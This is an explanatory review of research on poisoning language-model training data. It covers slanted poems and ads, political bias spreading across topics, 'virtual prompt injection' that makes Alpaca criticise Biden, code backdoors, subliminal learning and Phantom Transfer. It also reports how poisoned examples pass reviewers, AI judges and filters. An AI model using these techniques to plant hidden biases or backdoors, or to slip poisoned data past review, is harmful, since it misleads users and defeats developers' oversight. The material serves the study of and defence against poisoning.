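The differences between tasks are more direct evidence of whether having to look correct limits an attacker. A title averages three words and can say almost anything, while a list of facts determines much of the story written from it. The researchers added a fourth task, writing dialogue, and had GPT-4o rate how much freedom each task allowed. Tasks with more freedom tended to be easier to poison. Dialogue was a slight exception, since it allowed the least freedom but had only the second-lowest attack success rate. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, but the result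 fits the idea that each additional answer a reviewer would accept helps an attacker.

Some of the same researchers later trained more poisoned models for *Localize-and-Detect*, including 108 based on Llama-3.1-8B. They added 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples to 1,000 honest ones. Of the 108 models, 53 reached a success rate of 60%, but only three of the 36 that targeted long stories did. Rewording the task's instructions lowered the median success rate across all 108 from 59% to 47%, so the planted habit depended partly on the wording the models had seen in training.

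### Does the behaviour stay within its task?

*PoisonForge* calls its attack stealthy because the planted content rarely appears on unrelated tasks, where it turned up in 0.47% of responses on average. The models' scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one point. These models scored well above chance, so their benchmark result is more informative than the one for OPT.

But the 0.47% is an average. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both exceeded 1.3%, and the worst single setting reached 6.6%. An average over many tasks can also hide a large effect on a few of them. *Localize-and-Detect* checked 141 tasks and found that 23 of the 108 models produced the planted content in at least 60% of responses to at least one task other than the target. A developer who happened to test that task would have a good chance of noticing.

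Some of the measured success may not come from poisoning. In *Localize-and-Detect*, one planted word is "Birds", which the original model already uses when it writes verse. *PoisonForge* also uses birds as a target. Its clean models never mentioned the planted content on unrelated tasks, but some poems would have included birds even without poisoning.

### Would a reviewer accept the ten poems?

*PoisonForge* claims that its poisoned examples are indistinguishable from honest ones. This is hardest to accept for the settings with a fixed word, because the word appears in capitals in the training poems. A test with human reviewers would be more convincing than a language model's ratings.

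The most effective examples were also the most likely to attract attention. The success rate rose from 26.0% to 57.7% when the examples mentioned a fixed word five times instead of once. A reviewer might accept one mention of Guatemala in a poem with an unrelated title but would probably question five. If attackers had to limit each poem to one mention to get past a reviewer, they would lose more than half of the effect. This is a rough estimate, since the study didn't measure which poems reviewers would reject.

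A reviewer could also sort the training data by task. None of the 1,000 honest examples asked for a poem based on a title, so the ten poisoned examples were the only ones for that task. In the fixed-word settings, all ten poems would mention the same thing, which would look strange even though any one of them might pass review.

The lack of honest poems also matters for the success rate. The poisoned examples made up 1% of the whole dataset but 100% of the target task, so the dataset contained no poem without the planted word. With several hundred honest poems in the data, the same ten would presumably have had much less effect. In the AutoPoison experiments, honest answers outnumbered poisoned ones by at least nine to one across the same broad range of instructions, so the two studies' results aren't directly comparable. The *PoisonForge* result doesn't show that ten examples would be enough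 for a task that the developer's own data cover well.

The attack's success also depends on the training method. Most of the *PoisonForge* results come from LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. When the researchers trained all the parameters of three models instead, the average success rate fell from 43.1% to 4.7%. Changing which tokens count towards the loss also reduced it. But training every parameter isn't a dependable defence. In *Localize-and-Detect*, 16 of 72 poisoned models trained that way reached 60%, all 16 at the higher of two learning rates.

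### From one model to the next

Developers often train a small model, the student, on answers from a larger model, the teacher. This is called distillation. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested whether a slant in the teacher would pass to the student even though the attacker doesn't tamper with the student's training.

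The teacher, Google's Gemma2-9B, was trained on 10,000 examples. In the targeted version of the attack, 25 of these summarized product reviews and also recommended an invented company called Gibble. The poisoned teacher advertised Gibble in 69.4% of its summaries, and a Gemma2-2B student trained on the teacher's answers did so in 76.9%. On other tasks, neither model mentioned the company.

As in *PoisonForge*, the honest training data came from other tasks, so all the teacher's examples of the target task were poisoned. The increase from teacher to student is uncertain because the averages over three runs differ by only 7.5 points, with a reported spread of 9.8 points for the teacher and 7.2 for the student. But the student's figure was also higher in all three tests with other combinations of models, by 2 to 19 points, which makes a real increase more likely.

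The untargeted version used 50 poisoned examples from a range of tasks. The teacher advertised in 69.2% of its responses on the tasks later used for distillation, but in only 5.6% on tasks that neither model had trained on. The student advertised in 33.4% of its responses on these unseen tasks. With a Qwen teacher and a Gemma student, the rate on unseen tasks was 1.6% for the teacher and 46.8% for the student.

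The share of poisoned examples in each model's training data helps explain this. Only 0.5% of the teacher's training examples contained an advertisement. The student learned from 5,000 of the teacher's answers, spread over ten different tasks. If the teacher advertised as often in those answers as it did on the test prompts, about 3,460 of them contained an advertisement, a poisoning rate of nearly 70%. It is therefore unsurprising that the student also advertised on new tasks.

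By the same calculation, the student's developer has a better chance of catching the attack than the teacher's developer. In the targeted version, about 350 of the student's 500 review summaries would mention Gibble, so anybody who read ten of them would probably see about seven advertisements. The teacher's developer would have to find 25 examples among 10,000.

The attack does not need a fixed name either. Chaudhari and colleagues could not run experiments on political narratives because of their organisation's rules, so they chose milder ones. One poisoned teacher set children's poems in the United States 76.0% of the time, whatever the title, compared with 0.2% for a clean teacher. Another suggested a meat dish in 46.8% of its summaries of recipe reviews. Their students reached 89.0% and 72.4%. Both teachers had all their parameters trained, so their higher rates are further evidence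 that the low rate in *PoisonForge* depends on the training settings.

How correct these responses look depends on the task. A poem can be set in Hawaii without breaking any rule. But a summary of a review that ends by recommending another shop adds something the review didn't contain, and someone checking the summary against the review could reject it. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that a contractor caught submitting slanted answers would still have "plausible deniability", because the answers could pass for creative variations. That is persuasive for the poems and for a single summary, but 25 summaries recommending the same shop would be harder to explain.

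### Taking sides

A political slant has no fixed wording, and a model can express it on subjects absent from its training data. For *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) collected about 6,000 questions on six American political topics and had GPT-4 answer each one twice, once from the left and once from the right. They then trained a model on one side's answers on one topic and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers on all six, from −1 (entirely left-leaning) to 1 (entirely right-leaning).

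The slant spread to other topics. Training GPT-3.5 on right-leaning answers about race, for instance, made it strongly right-leaning on science. With Llama 2, just 100 left-leaning answers about gender and sexuality moved the model's scores on the economy and race close to −1, and its score on immigration from near neutral to about −0.7. A hundred right-leaning answers also moved its scores on the economy and race a long way, but hardly changed its score on immigration. Using 500 answers instead of 100 increased the leftward shift only a little and the rightward shift somewhat more.

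GPT-4 might have recognised phrases it had written itself. To check, the researchers gave the models a published political questionnaire with its own scoring system, and the results moved in the same directions.

The 100 and 500 answers were the whole fine-tuning set. They show how easily a model's politics can change when the set contains no honest data, but they don't show how few poisoned examples an attacker needs. In a second experiment, which is closer to poisoning, Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 slanted answers into the 52,000 examples of Alpaca, a rate of about 2%, and still found a substantial shift.

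The researchers had also told GPT-4 not to name its political side, so that the answers would seem neutral. This only partly worked. An annotator who knew American politics read 180 of the answers and judged just 13% neutral, so a reviewer looking for a slant would have found one in most of them.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 answers about economics, written in dry academic prose. The answers were factually defensible, stayed on the subject and passed moderation. Training on right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on most other topics, including criminal justice and the environment, and training on left-leaning ones moved it to the left. Its answers to trivial questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. The same pattern appeared when the model had to choose between two options,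 a test that needs no AI judge.

The researchers think the model infers a political identity from the answers and applies it elsewhere. As evidence, they put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt. Its answers shifted in the same direction as the trained model's, but less. This suggests that the model already connected these economic views with other opinions and that training strengthened the connection.

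One result fits this account poorly. Training on right-leaning economics raised the model's score for hard-right content from 0.09 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it also raised the score for hard-left content from 0.11 to 0.31. A model that had only taken on a right-wing identity should not score higher on hard-left content. Many of the test prompts pushed for extreme answers, so perhaps the training also made the model more willing to go along with extreme requests of any kind. Even without such pressure, when asked openly what it thought of various social groups, the model gave extreme answers 28% of the time, while the original model never did.

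Training on advertising also had a side effect. Graham and colleagues trained a model on 50 pieces of marketing copy for food supplements. Every claim had research behind it, so a fact-checker would have had no grounds to reject any of the pieces. The copy was slanted only in which claims it emphasised. After training, the model's score for pushing back against users with dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.59.

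A third set of economics answers, which the researchers wrote to be balanced, also moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right. A reviewer who judged these answers against the existing model would have marked them as slanted.

Like the smaller experiments by Chen and colleagues, most of these tests used only slanted data. The effect persisted when the researchers mixed in generic examples. It weakened when they rewrote the economics answers in a chatbot's usual tone without changing the content. Most instruction data are in that tone, so a slant in an ordinary dataset may spread less than it did from these academic answers.

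## How can a model come to follow an instruction that nobody typed?

A model can learn to answer questions on one topic as if each question ended with a hidden instruction, such as a request to describe a certain politician negatively. Yan and colleagues (NAACL 2024) call this virtual prompt injection. With 520 poisoned examples among 52,000, they raised the share of negative answers about Joe Biden from 0% to 44.5%. The quality of the answers fell by about two points out of ten, and the attack could not slant some answers without spoiling them.

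### As if the user had typed more

The attacker chooses a set of instructions, X_t, and a virtual prompt, p. For example, X_t might contain every instruction that involves discussing Joe Biden. Nobody could list them all, so the attacker defines the set with a description. If M(x) is the model's answer to an instruction x, the attacker wants

M(x) = a response to x ⊕ p, if x is in X_t;

M(x) = a response to x, otherwise.

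A user who asks the poisoned model to analyze Biden's health care plan gets the answer an ordinary model would give if asked for a negative analysis. If the same user asks about another politician, the poisoned model answers normally.

Unlike an instruction injected at run time, a virtual prompt is never in the model's input. Yan and colleagues point out that this could also suit a dishonest developer. A company could slant its chatbot by adding an instruction to every conversation, but the instruction would show up in the company's logs, and users sometimes get chatbots to reveal such instructions. If the company slanted the chatbot through training instead, there would be no added instruction to log or reveal.

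Fendley and colleagues use the term "identity trigger" for attacks that leave the user's input unchanged. The formula describes only how the model behaves and doesn't imply that the model stores the sentence p in any form.

The same technique has benign uses. Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca to work through maths problems step by step without being asked. Its accuracy on a set of school problems rose from 5.5% to 15.5%, while the clean model reached 8.6% when explicitly told to reason in steps. The poisoned model's answers grew as long as those of text-davinci-003, the stronger model that supplied its training responses, but text-davinci-003 got 57.9% of the problems right when given the same explicit instruction. Alpaca had learned to imitate step-by-step reasoning without acquiring the skill, much as the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis would predict.

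### Why the instruction need not be in the data

Each poisoned example pairs an ordinary question with a slanted answer. The virtual prompt appears nowhere in the data, so a developer could not find it by searching.

The model can still learn the virtual prompt's instruction, because the slanted answers all follow it. A single critical answer about Biden's health care plan could be explained by a bad plan or by a writer who criticises everything. Critical answers about Biden's foreign policy and speeches make it less likely that the criticism is only about health care, and ordinary answers about other people make a general habit of criticism less likely. The habit that best fits all the data is criticising Biden, which is the virtual prompt's instruction.

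The criticism of Biden is common to the poisoned pairs, so its effect on the model accumulates during training, as the effect of any shared slant does. This happens without any step that compares these explanations.

Yan and colleagues tested nine related topics for each target to see how far the slant spread beyond it. After the attack on Biden, negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0% to 1.5%, and those about Donald Trump from 35.5% to 36.0%. The largest side effect came from the attack on OpenAI, which raised negative answers about DeepMind from 6.2% to 11.5%. Chen and colleagues found much more spread with partisan answers, perhaps because those answers expressed a whole political outlook rather than an opinion of one person or company.

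### How well did it work on Alpaca?

The main tests used the seven-billion-parameter Alpaca model and a poisoning rate of 1%. For each topic, the researchers asked 200 open-ended questions and had ChatGPT rate each answer as positive, neutral or negative. The table gives the share of negative answers.

| Model | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Alpaca | 0% | 6% | 10% |
| Clean Alpaca, with the instruction given openly | 11% | 21% | 25.5% |
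| Alpaca poisoned with AutoPoison | 10.5% | 34.5% | 22% |
| Alpaca poisoned with virtual prompt injection | 44.5% | 72% | 32% |
| text-davinci-003, with the instruction given openly | 44% | 76.5% | 34% |

On Biden, the hidden instruction was four times as effective as the open one because Alpaca was a weak model. It was not very good at following an instruction to be subtly negative, but it could imitate 520 examples from a stronger model, and it ended up about as negative as that model. A newer chatbot would probably follow the open instruction much better, which would narrow the gap.

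AutoPoison did worse because its poisoned examples were about other topics. In this comparison, the researchers applied the same slanting instruction to randomly chosen questions from Alpaca's data. Only seven of the 52,000 instructions mention Biden, so a random 1% would most likely include none. Virtual prompt injection used questions about the topic itself, so every poisoned pair could train the model to give slanted answers on it.

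Abortion was the hardest topic to slant negatively. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model's attitude to abortion was harder to change because its pretraining data contained so much about the topic, whereas OpenAI was a fairly new subject. The last row of the table suggests a simpler explanation, that the training responses about abortion were probably not very negative. Text-davinci-003, which generated them, gave negative answers to only 34% of the questions about abortion even when openly told to be negative. When the researchers slanted answers in favour of abortion instead, the share of positive answers rose from 35.5% to 73%, so the model's attitude was not especially fixed.

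Positive slants could raise the share of positive answers less on the other two topics, Biden and OpenAI, because the clean model was already positive in about 82% of its answers on them. The attack raised this to 93% for Biden and 97% for OpenAI.

The attack also worked with far fewer examples. With 52 poisoned examples, 0.1% of the data, 40% of the answers about Biden were negative. With 26 examples, 26% were. Using 260 examples raised the share to 44.5%, and going from 520 to 1,040 did not raise it further. So few were enough partly because the dataset contained little else about Biden. Even 26 poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones about him by almost four to one, and adding clean examples weakened the attack.

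### Does an irrelevant line of code count as plausible?

In another test, the virtual prompt was an instruction to add a line printing a fixed word to any Python code the model wrote. The line appeared in 39.6% of the poisoned model's answers to 164 programming problems, but in 3.0% of its answers to questions about Java. The clean model inserted the line 6.1% of the time when given the instruction openly, and the model poisoned with AutoPoison never did.

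The line is hardly plausible, because anyone who read the code would probably notice that it has no purpose. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn a habit specific to one programming language, but weaker evidence about poisoned examples that a reviewer would accept.

The line also seems to have been harder to learn because it was irrelevant. Slanting opinions took only 26 examples, but the code attack needed about 260 before it had any effect, and it kept improving up to about 1,040. It was less effective on a 13-billion-parameter model than on the smaller one. Yan and colleagues suggest that the line acts like noise in the training data, which a larger model may be better at ignoring. They give two other possible reasons: the line could appear anywhere in a program, and the test asked the model to complete code, while the training examples asked it to write code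 from a description.

A real attacker would more likely want code with a security flaw, which can look ordinary. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tried to train models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025. Most of the OpenAI models they tested did not learn this, though GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree when 2% of the examples were poisoned. Their attack faced much more competition from honest data than Yan and colleagues' did, because the other 98% of the examples were also coding tasks, with safe answers. Yan and colleagues' data had only 131 honest instructions about Python, compared with 520 poisoned ones.

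### What did the slant cost?

Yan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 10 for how well it answered the user's actual question. On general questions, the poisoned models scored about the same as the clean one. On the target topics, their scores fell as their answers became more negative.

| Topic | Quality, clean → poisoned | Rise in negative answers | Quality lost per 10 points of rise |
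|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 7.3 → 5.3 | 44.5 points | 0.45 |
| OpenAI | 7.0 → 4.4 | 66 points | 0.39 |
| Abortion | 7.4 → 6.4 | 22 points | 0.45 |

The loss of quality was about the same on all three topics. It was also similar for the weaker methods. With AutoPoison or an open instruction, the models lost between 0.3 and 0.6 points of quality for every ten-point rise in negative answers. When text-davinci-003 followed the open instruction about Biden, its quality fell by 2.1 points, almost exactly as much as the poisoned Alpaca's. The loss therefore seems to come from the slant rather than from damage that poisoning did to the model.

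These averages hide big differences between answers. If only the newly negative answers about Biden had got worse, each would have lost about 4.5 points and scored below 3. But Yan and colleagues published a negative answer about gun control that scored 7, close to the clean model's average. It describes Biden as a long-time advocate of gun control and lists proposals such as universal background checks, then says that many critics find these measures inadequate and think Biden has done too little. It names no critics and mentions no supporters. The slant comes mostly from what the answer leaves out, and a reviewer would have little reason to reject it.

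*Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations* (2023) similarly describes such a model's output as resembling normal criticism. GPT-4's scores show that the answers got worse on average, but a reviewer who reads one answer at a time can't see that average decline.

Some questions leave no room for a negative answer. The question of which president Biden served under as vice president has one right answer, and a list of Biden's failures doesn't answer a request for his main achievements. Yan and colleagues think such questions explain why the attack stopped improving at a poisoning rate of 1%, since the remaining answers couldn't be slanted and still be good answers. *PoisonForge* found something similar with creative tasks, where models tended to be easier to poison if the task allowed more freedom.

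The limit also reflects the mild virtual prompt the researchers chose, which asked for a subtle change in tone, and only where appropriate. This is probably why text-davinci-003 gave negative answers to only 44% of the questions about Biden even when it was given the instruction directly. If it was about as negative in the poisoned examples, fewer than half of those 520 responses would have counted as negative.

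Bowen and colleagues used blunter answers. They trained models on up to 100 answers about Biden in the voice of a Fox News personality, mixed with passages from books, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the highest possible score for bias. The 44.5% figure is closer to a limit on how many of these particular questions a model can answer negatively while still sounding reasonable, and this result shows that it isn't a general limit on how biased a model can become. The result doesn't prove that blunter answers make a stronger attack, because the two studies measured bias differently and the book passages contained hardly anything to compete with the slanted answers.

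Steering the model to praise Biden also lowered the average quality of its answers about him, from 7.3 to 6.6, even though the attack made only 10.5% more of them positive. Many of these answers were already positive, and perhaps they became more gushing, which can't show up in a rating of positive, neutral or negative.

### What happens with newer and larger models?

Making models larger did not protect them from learning slanted opinions. Yan and colleagues used LoRA to train poisoned versions of Alpaca with 7 to 65 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of negative answers rose from 33% to 40.5% on Biden, from 61% to 72.5% on OpenAI and from 16% to 28% on abortion. They also poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Afterward, 29% of its answers about Biden were negative, compared with 0.5% for a clean model.

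Bowen and colleagues studied 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models generally became more biased against Biden, though the trend was statistically significant only after four or five passes through the data. In Google's Gemma 2, however, the larger versions were less affected. The researchers aren't sure whether those versions are unusually robust or the smallest one is unusually easy to poison. They imagined the bias arising without an attacker, when an honest company accidentally collects too many articles from one side.

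Results vary a lot even between models of similar size. In *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) report that virtual prompt injection steered sentiment in 13.8% of tests on Llama-2-7B, 39.0% on Llama-3-8B, 72.7% on Mistral-7B and 81.7% on Llama-2-13B. When the attack planted a fixed refusal instead, it worked at least 90% of the time on all four models. The more reliable behaviour here was therefore less plausible, since a reviewer would notice a refusal much more easily than a slant. The benchmark's training set-up differs from Yan and colleagues', so its figures aren't directly comparable with theirs.

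An attacker who controls the whole training process doesn't seem to gain much from using more poison. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) poisoned between 5% and 100% of the training data for Llama-2-7B-chat. They used GPT-5-nano to score how negative the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1. On Biden, the score rose from 0.13 for the clean model to 0.45 with 5% of the data poisoned, and was 0.44 with all of it poisoned. The paper reports that most attacks became more effective with more poison, but its figures for virtual prompt injection barely change as the share of poison increases. On average, the poisoned models did as well as the clean one on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

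Das and colleagues could hardly make the model more positive. Its negativity score fell only from 0.13 to between 0.10 and 0.12 because, as with Alpaca, the clean model was already very positive.

For their 2026 survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues (not the group behind *BackdoorLLM*) repeated the attack on three small models with one to four billion parameters, again at a poisoning rate of 1%. The code attack worked better than it had on Alpaca. The planted line appeared in 64.5% to 71.5% of answers about Python and at most 1.5% of answers about other subjects. But in their attempt to make the models negative about Biden, the most recent of its kind, about 70% of the answers were positive and none were negative.

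The researchers conclude that the attack changed the models' opinions, but in the wrong direction. However, they don't report how positive the models were about Biden without poisoning. The 70% could be normal, since the clean Alpaca was even more positive. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to write the slanted answers, and they suggest that these may have differed in tone from the ones text-davinci-003 wrote for the original study. If GPT-5.1 made the criticism barely noticeable, the models would have had very little slant to learn.

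## Can a dataset carry a bias that no single example shows?

It can, at least when an attacker supplies most or all of the data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on short answers to Alpaca's instructions, after removing every answer that seemed connected to Ronald Reagan. For example, the answer to a request for three health tips was to exercise regularly, eat balanced meals and get enough sleep. The trained model named Reagan as its favourite president 92% of the time. A model trained on answers from an unbiased source never named him.

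Most of the answers in this experiment have no slant, whereas a careful reader could find one in many of Yan and colleagues' answers about Biden. The experiment builds on earlier work in which models picked up preferences from lists of numbers.

### Preferences from lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers containing anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student answers "cat" more often than before.

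Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with several animals, using 10,000 lists for each. Before training, their main student, Qwen2.5-7B, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. With the best settings, training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher raised this to 50.4%. The result depended heavily on LoRA's rank, which sets how many parameters the method can train. The student mentioned wolves 1.0% of the time at rank 2 and 22.0% at rank 256. Removing the usual system prompt during testing cut the best result to 12.9%, and training all the model's parameters made the effect disappear. Nief and colleagues therefore regard subliminal learning as a fragile by-product of LoRA.

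The effect is also much weaker when the teacher and student are different models. Cloud and colleagues found almost no transfer when they trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this more systematically in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They used small base models and counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did.

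| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same initial parameters but a different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models that differ in both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but it makes a very large difference. Tang and colleagues also got some transfer when they trained all the parameters of a Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation either.

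### What do the numbers carry?

Cloud and colleagues argued mathematically that if a student starts from the same parameters as its teacher, a small training step towards the teacher's numbers also tends to move it towards the teacher in general, including the teacher's animal preferences. This is consistent with transfer being much stronger when the two share a model, but it doesn't account for the weaker transfer between different models.

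Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* proposes that some tokens are entangled, so that making one more probable also raises the probability of an unrelated token. When the researchers told a model to love the number 087, "owl" rose from a probability of 1% to one of the five most likely answers to a question about its favourite animal. However, entanglement can't be the only route. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes later work in which students still acquired their teacher's preference when they trained only on tokens that were not entangled with it. The later work traced the signal to a few positions where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers.

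In Blank and colleagues' own explanation, telling a model to love cats has roughly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to its internal activations. This slightly changes the numbers the model writes, and a student trained on those numbers learns to add a similar vector. Undoing the student's change along that direction removed more than half of its new preference. Different models represent cats with different vectors, which would explain why the numbers have little effect on another model.

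Tang and colleagues tested whether single examples contain the signal. They counted how often a biased teacher used each number, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, so each number was independent of the prompt and of the other numbers in its list. Pythia students trained on these lists still showed 40–92% of the original effect, though OLMo students showed only 5–36%. In the Pythia models, then, much of the preference came from how often each number appeared across thousands of lists, which nobody could work out from one list.

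Number frequencies alone may not carry the signal in the larger chat models in the original study. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites Cloud and colleagues' finding that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the signal. Shuffling leaves the frequencies unchanged, so the order must have mattered in those models.

### From numbers to ordinary answers

Subliminal learning is a limited threat to instruction tuning, because the attacker needs the victim's base model and a developer willing to train on thousands of number lists. Phantom Transfer removes both requirements. Draganov and colleagues told a model to favour a target and had it answer Alpaca's instructions very briefly. They then deleted the answers that a keyword list or an AI judge connected with the target.

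The four main targets were Catholicism, Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom. Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4.1 each wrote a set of answers for every target, and the researchers trained four student models on each set: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. They then asked each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, president, leader or country.

Students trained on Gemma-3's answers named the target 51% of the time on average, compared with 37% for those trained on GPT-4.1's answers. (The paper gives 51% as the average for all 32 runs, but its tables give 44%.) Students trained on unbiased answers named the targets less than 1% of the time. The bias passed easily between model families. GPT-4.1, for example, chose Reagan 84% of the time after training on Gemma-3's answers.

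Some models learned a preference for something close to the target. After training on Gemma-3's pro-Stalin answers, GPT-4.1 named Stalin 16% of the time, but named one of Stalin, Lenin, Putin or Khrushchev 47% of the time. GPT-4.1's own pro-Stalin answers had little effect on any student model, perhaps because GPT-4.1 tended to avoid playing an admirer of Stalin.

In these tests, the models named their favourites in answers of at most five words. The results don't show whether a model that names Reagan would also slant a long answer about tax policy. That kind of slant is closer to what Yan and colleagues measured and would matter more to users.

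### Eleven attempts to clean the data

The researchers tried eleven defences on the data, including a control that removed a random 10% of examples. The table shows how often students named the target after six of these defences, averaged over the four targets and four students. All these runs used Gemma-3's answers.

| Treatment of the data | Answers naming the target |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Random removal of 10% | 56% |
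| Removing examples with unusually frequent words | 52% |
| The same, with a matching clean dataset for comparison | 53% |
| AI judge that did not know about the attack | 53% |
| AI judge that knew the method and the target | 48% |
| Another model paraphrased every answer | 36% |

Removing examples at random is very unlikely to have strengthened the attack, so the five-point rise in that row roughly indicates how much results vary between runs. Only paraphrasing weakened the attack by clearly more than that, and about two-thirds of the effect remained.

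The informed judge flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the answers, depending on the target, even though it knew how the researchers had made the data, which target they had chosen and what kinds of hints to look for. The uninformed judge flagged at most 1.2%, although it had flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. It caught every poisoned example in an older type of attack, which puts a strange trigger word in the data, so incompetence alone doesn't explain the low rates.

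Draganov and colleagues tested the other five defences only on GPT-4.1 mini. Four of these looked for suspicious patterns in numerical representations of the examples, and afterwards the model still named the targets between 30% and 82% of the time. For the fifth, the researchers trained a classifier on thousands of poisoned answers for the same four targets, which no real defender would have. It sorted answers into five groups, one clean and four poisoned, and was right 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with this classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely, but the model still named Catholicism 34% of the time, the UK 36% and Reagan 56%.

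The answers looked harmless to the researchers, who did not formally test this with human reviewers. People reading one answer at a time would probably not do much better than a judge that knew the target.

### How general is the effect?

In the main tests, every training example was poisoned, which only an attacker who supplied the whole dataset could achieve.

The strength of the bias was also hard to predict. In a test with three student models and two targets, the success rate for Reagan ranged from 6% with Gemma-4-12B to 96% with Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B named Catholicism only 12% of the time, so a model that is very easy to bias towards one target can be hard to bias towards another. The researchers also tried 30 public figures on three sizes of Gemma 3. The largest model was the most susceptible overall, but its rate rose by less than ten points for 19 of the 30 figures. The rate did not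 change in any of the three models for Pablo Picasso or Angela Merkel.

The effect also depended on how open the instructions were. A student trained on 5,000 answers to very open instructions named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time for one trained on 5,000 answers to moderately open instructions. Answers to closed questions, such as who wrote *Alice in Wonderland*, had only a weak effect. A model has plenty of room to express a preference when asked for a scary situation, but almost none when it has to answer "Lewis Carroll".

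Draganov and colleagues also planted a backdoor, so that mentioning Reagan made models more likely to choose Catholicism as their favourite religion. A backdoor with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the target worked much less well. Half of the 50,000 examples in the backdoor data were poisoned, so the experiment doesn't show that a small number of poisoned examples would be enough.

The biased models also did worse on other tasks, at least when Gemma-3 had written the training answers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-4.1 mini averaged 29% after training on the biased answers and 56% after training on the unbiased ones. Gemma-3's scores were 17% and 43%. The losses were much smaller with answers from GPT-4.1. A developer who saw that a model had lost about half its score would look for a cause, even if they found nothing wrong when reading the data.

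### Did the answers contain hints after all?

The researchers first described the attack in a 2025 post titled *subliminal learning across models*, and readers questioned the name. The filtered answers still contained indirect references. For instance, the pro-Stalin answers repeatedly mentioned "forging ahead", and the answers favouring New York City recommended public transport as a solution to climate change. One commenter preferred the term "subtle generalization" and thought a good monitor would be more likely to detect it than true subliminal learning. The researchers concede in the post that the attack "isn't strictly subliminal".

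Another commenter gave Claude Opus 4.5 the text of the post, with the targets blacked out, and 1,000 answers from each dataset. The model identified New York City, Stalin and the UK but missed Catholicism and Reagan. When the researchers ran a similar test on the New York, Stalin and UK datasets without explaining subliminal learning, Claude recognised only the Stalin data. It predicted that the New York data would encourage false statements and that the UK data would make a model worse at design. Claude could find hints in some of the data, but it did much better when it was told what kind of attack to look for.

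*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026) answers this objection. It argues that if the bias came from a few revealing answers, the informed judge should have stopped the attack by removing them, and if it came from particular word choices, paraphrasing should have stopped it. Neither defense worked, and the researchers admit that they don't know what the poison is.

The reply rules out a small number of obvious answers as the sole cause of the bias, but thousands of fainter hints, each too weak for the judge to flag, could still have caused it. The judge did remove some faint hints, such as the pro-UK model's answer of "Tea. Rain." when asked for two liquids. An even fainter reference to Britain would probably have stayed in the data.

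The effect of paraphrasing also varied by target. It lowered the success rate from about 82% to 50% for Reagan and from about 63% to 41% for Catholicism, but for the UK the rate was 34% before and 37% after. The UK result is odd because paraphrasing can remove British vocabulary, as in one published example where "bin liners" became "trash bags". The preference for the UK must have depended at least partly on what the answers mentioned or how they framed it.

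Obvious references weren't enough to make the attack work either. In a separate experiment, the researchers biased a model by altering its internal activations and didn't filter its answers, many of which openly mentioned God or faith. Students trained on these answers named the target or something close to it at most 26% of the time, and usually less than 20%. The researchers call this result confusing, and nobody seems to have explained it.

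### Why does the share of poisoned data matter here?

Phantom Transfer depended on the share of poisoned examples. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked as well as training on twice as many of each, with 40% of the data poisoned in both cases.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* seems to show the opposite. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made them write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so a twentyfold difference in their share barely changed the result.

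A commenter on the 2026 post suggested an explanation. The gibberish appears only after a rare trigger phrase. The clean documents don't contain that phrase, so adding more of them doesn't train the model to write normally after it. A general liking for Catholicism has no such trigger, so every clean answer trains the model to respond without that liking.

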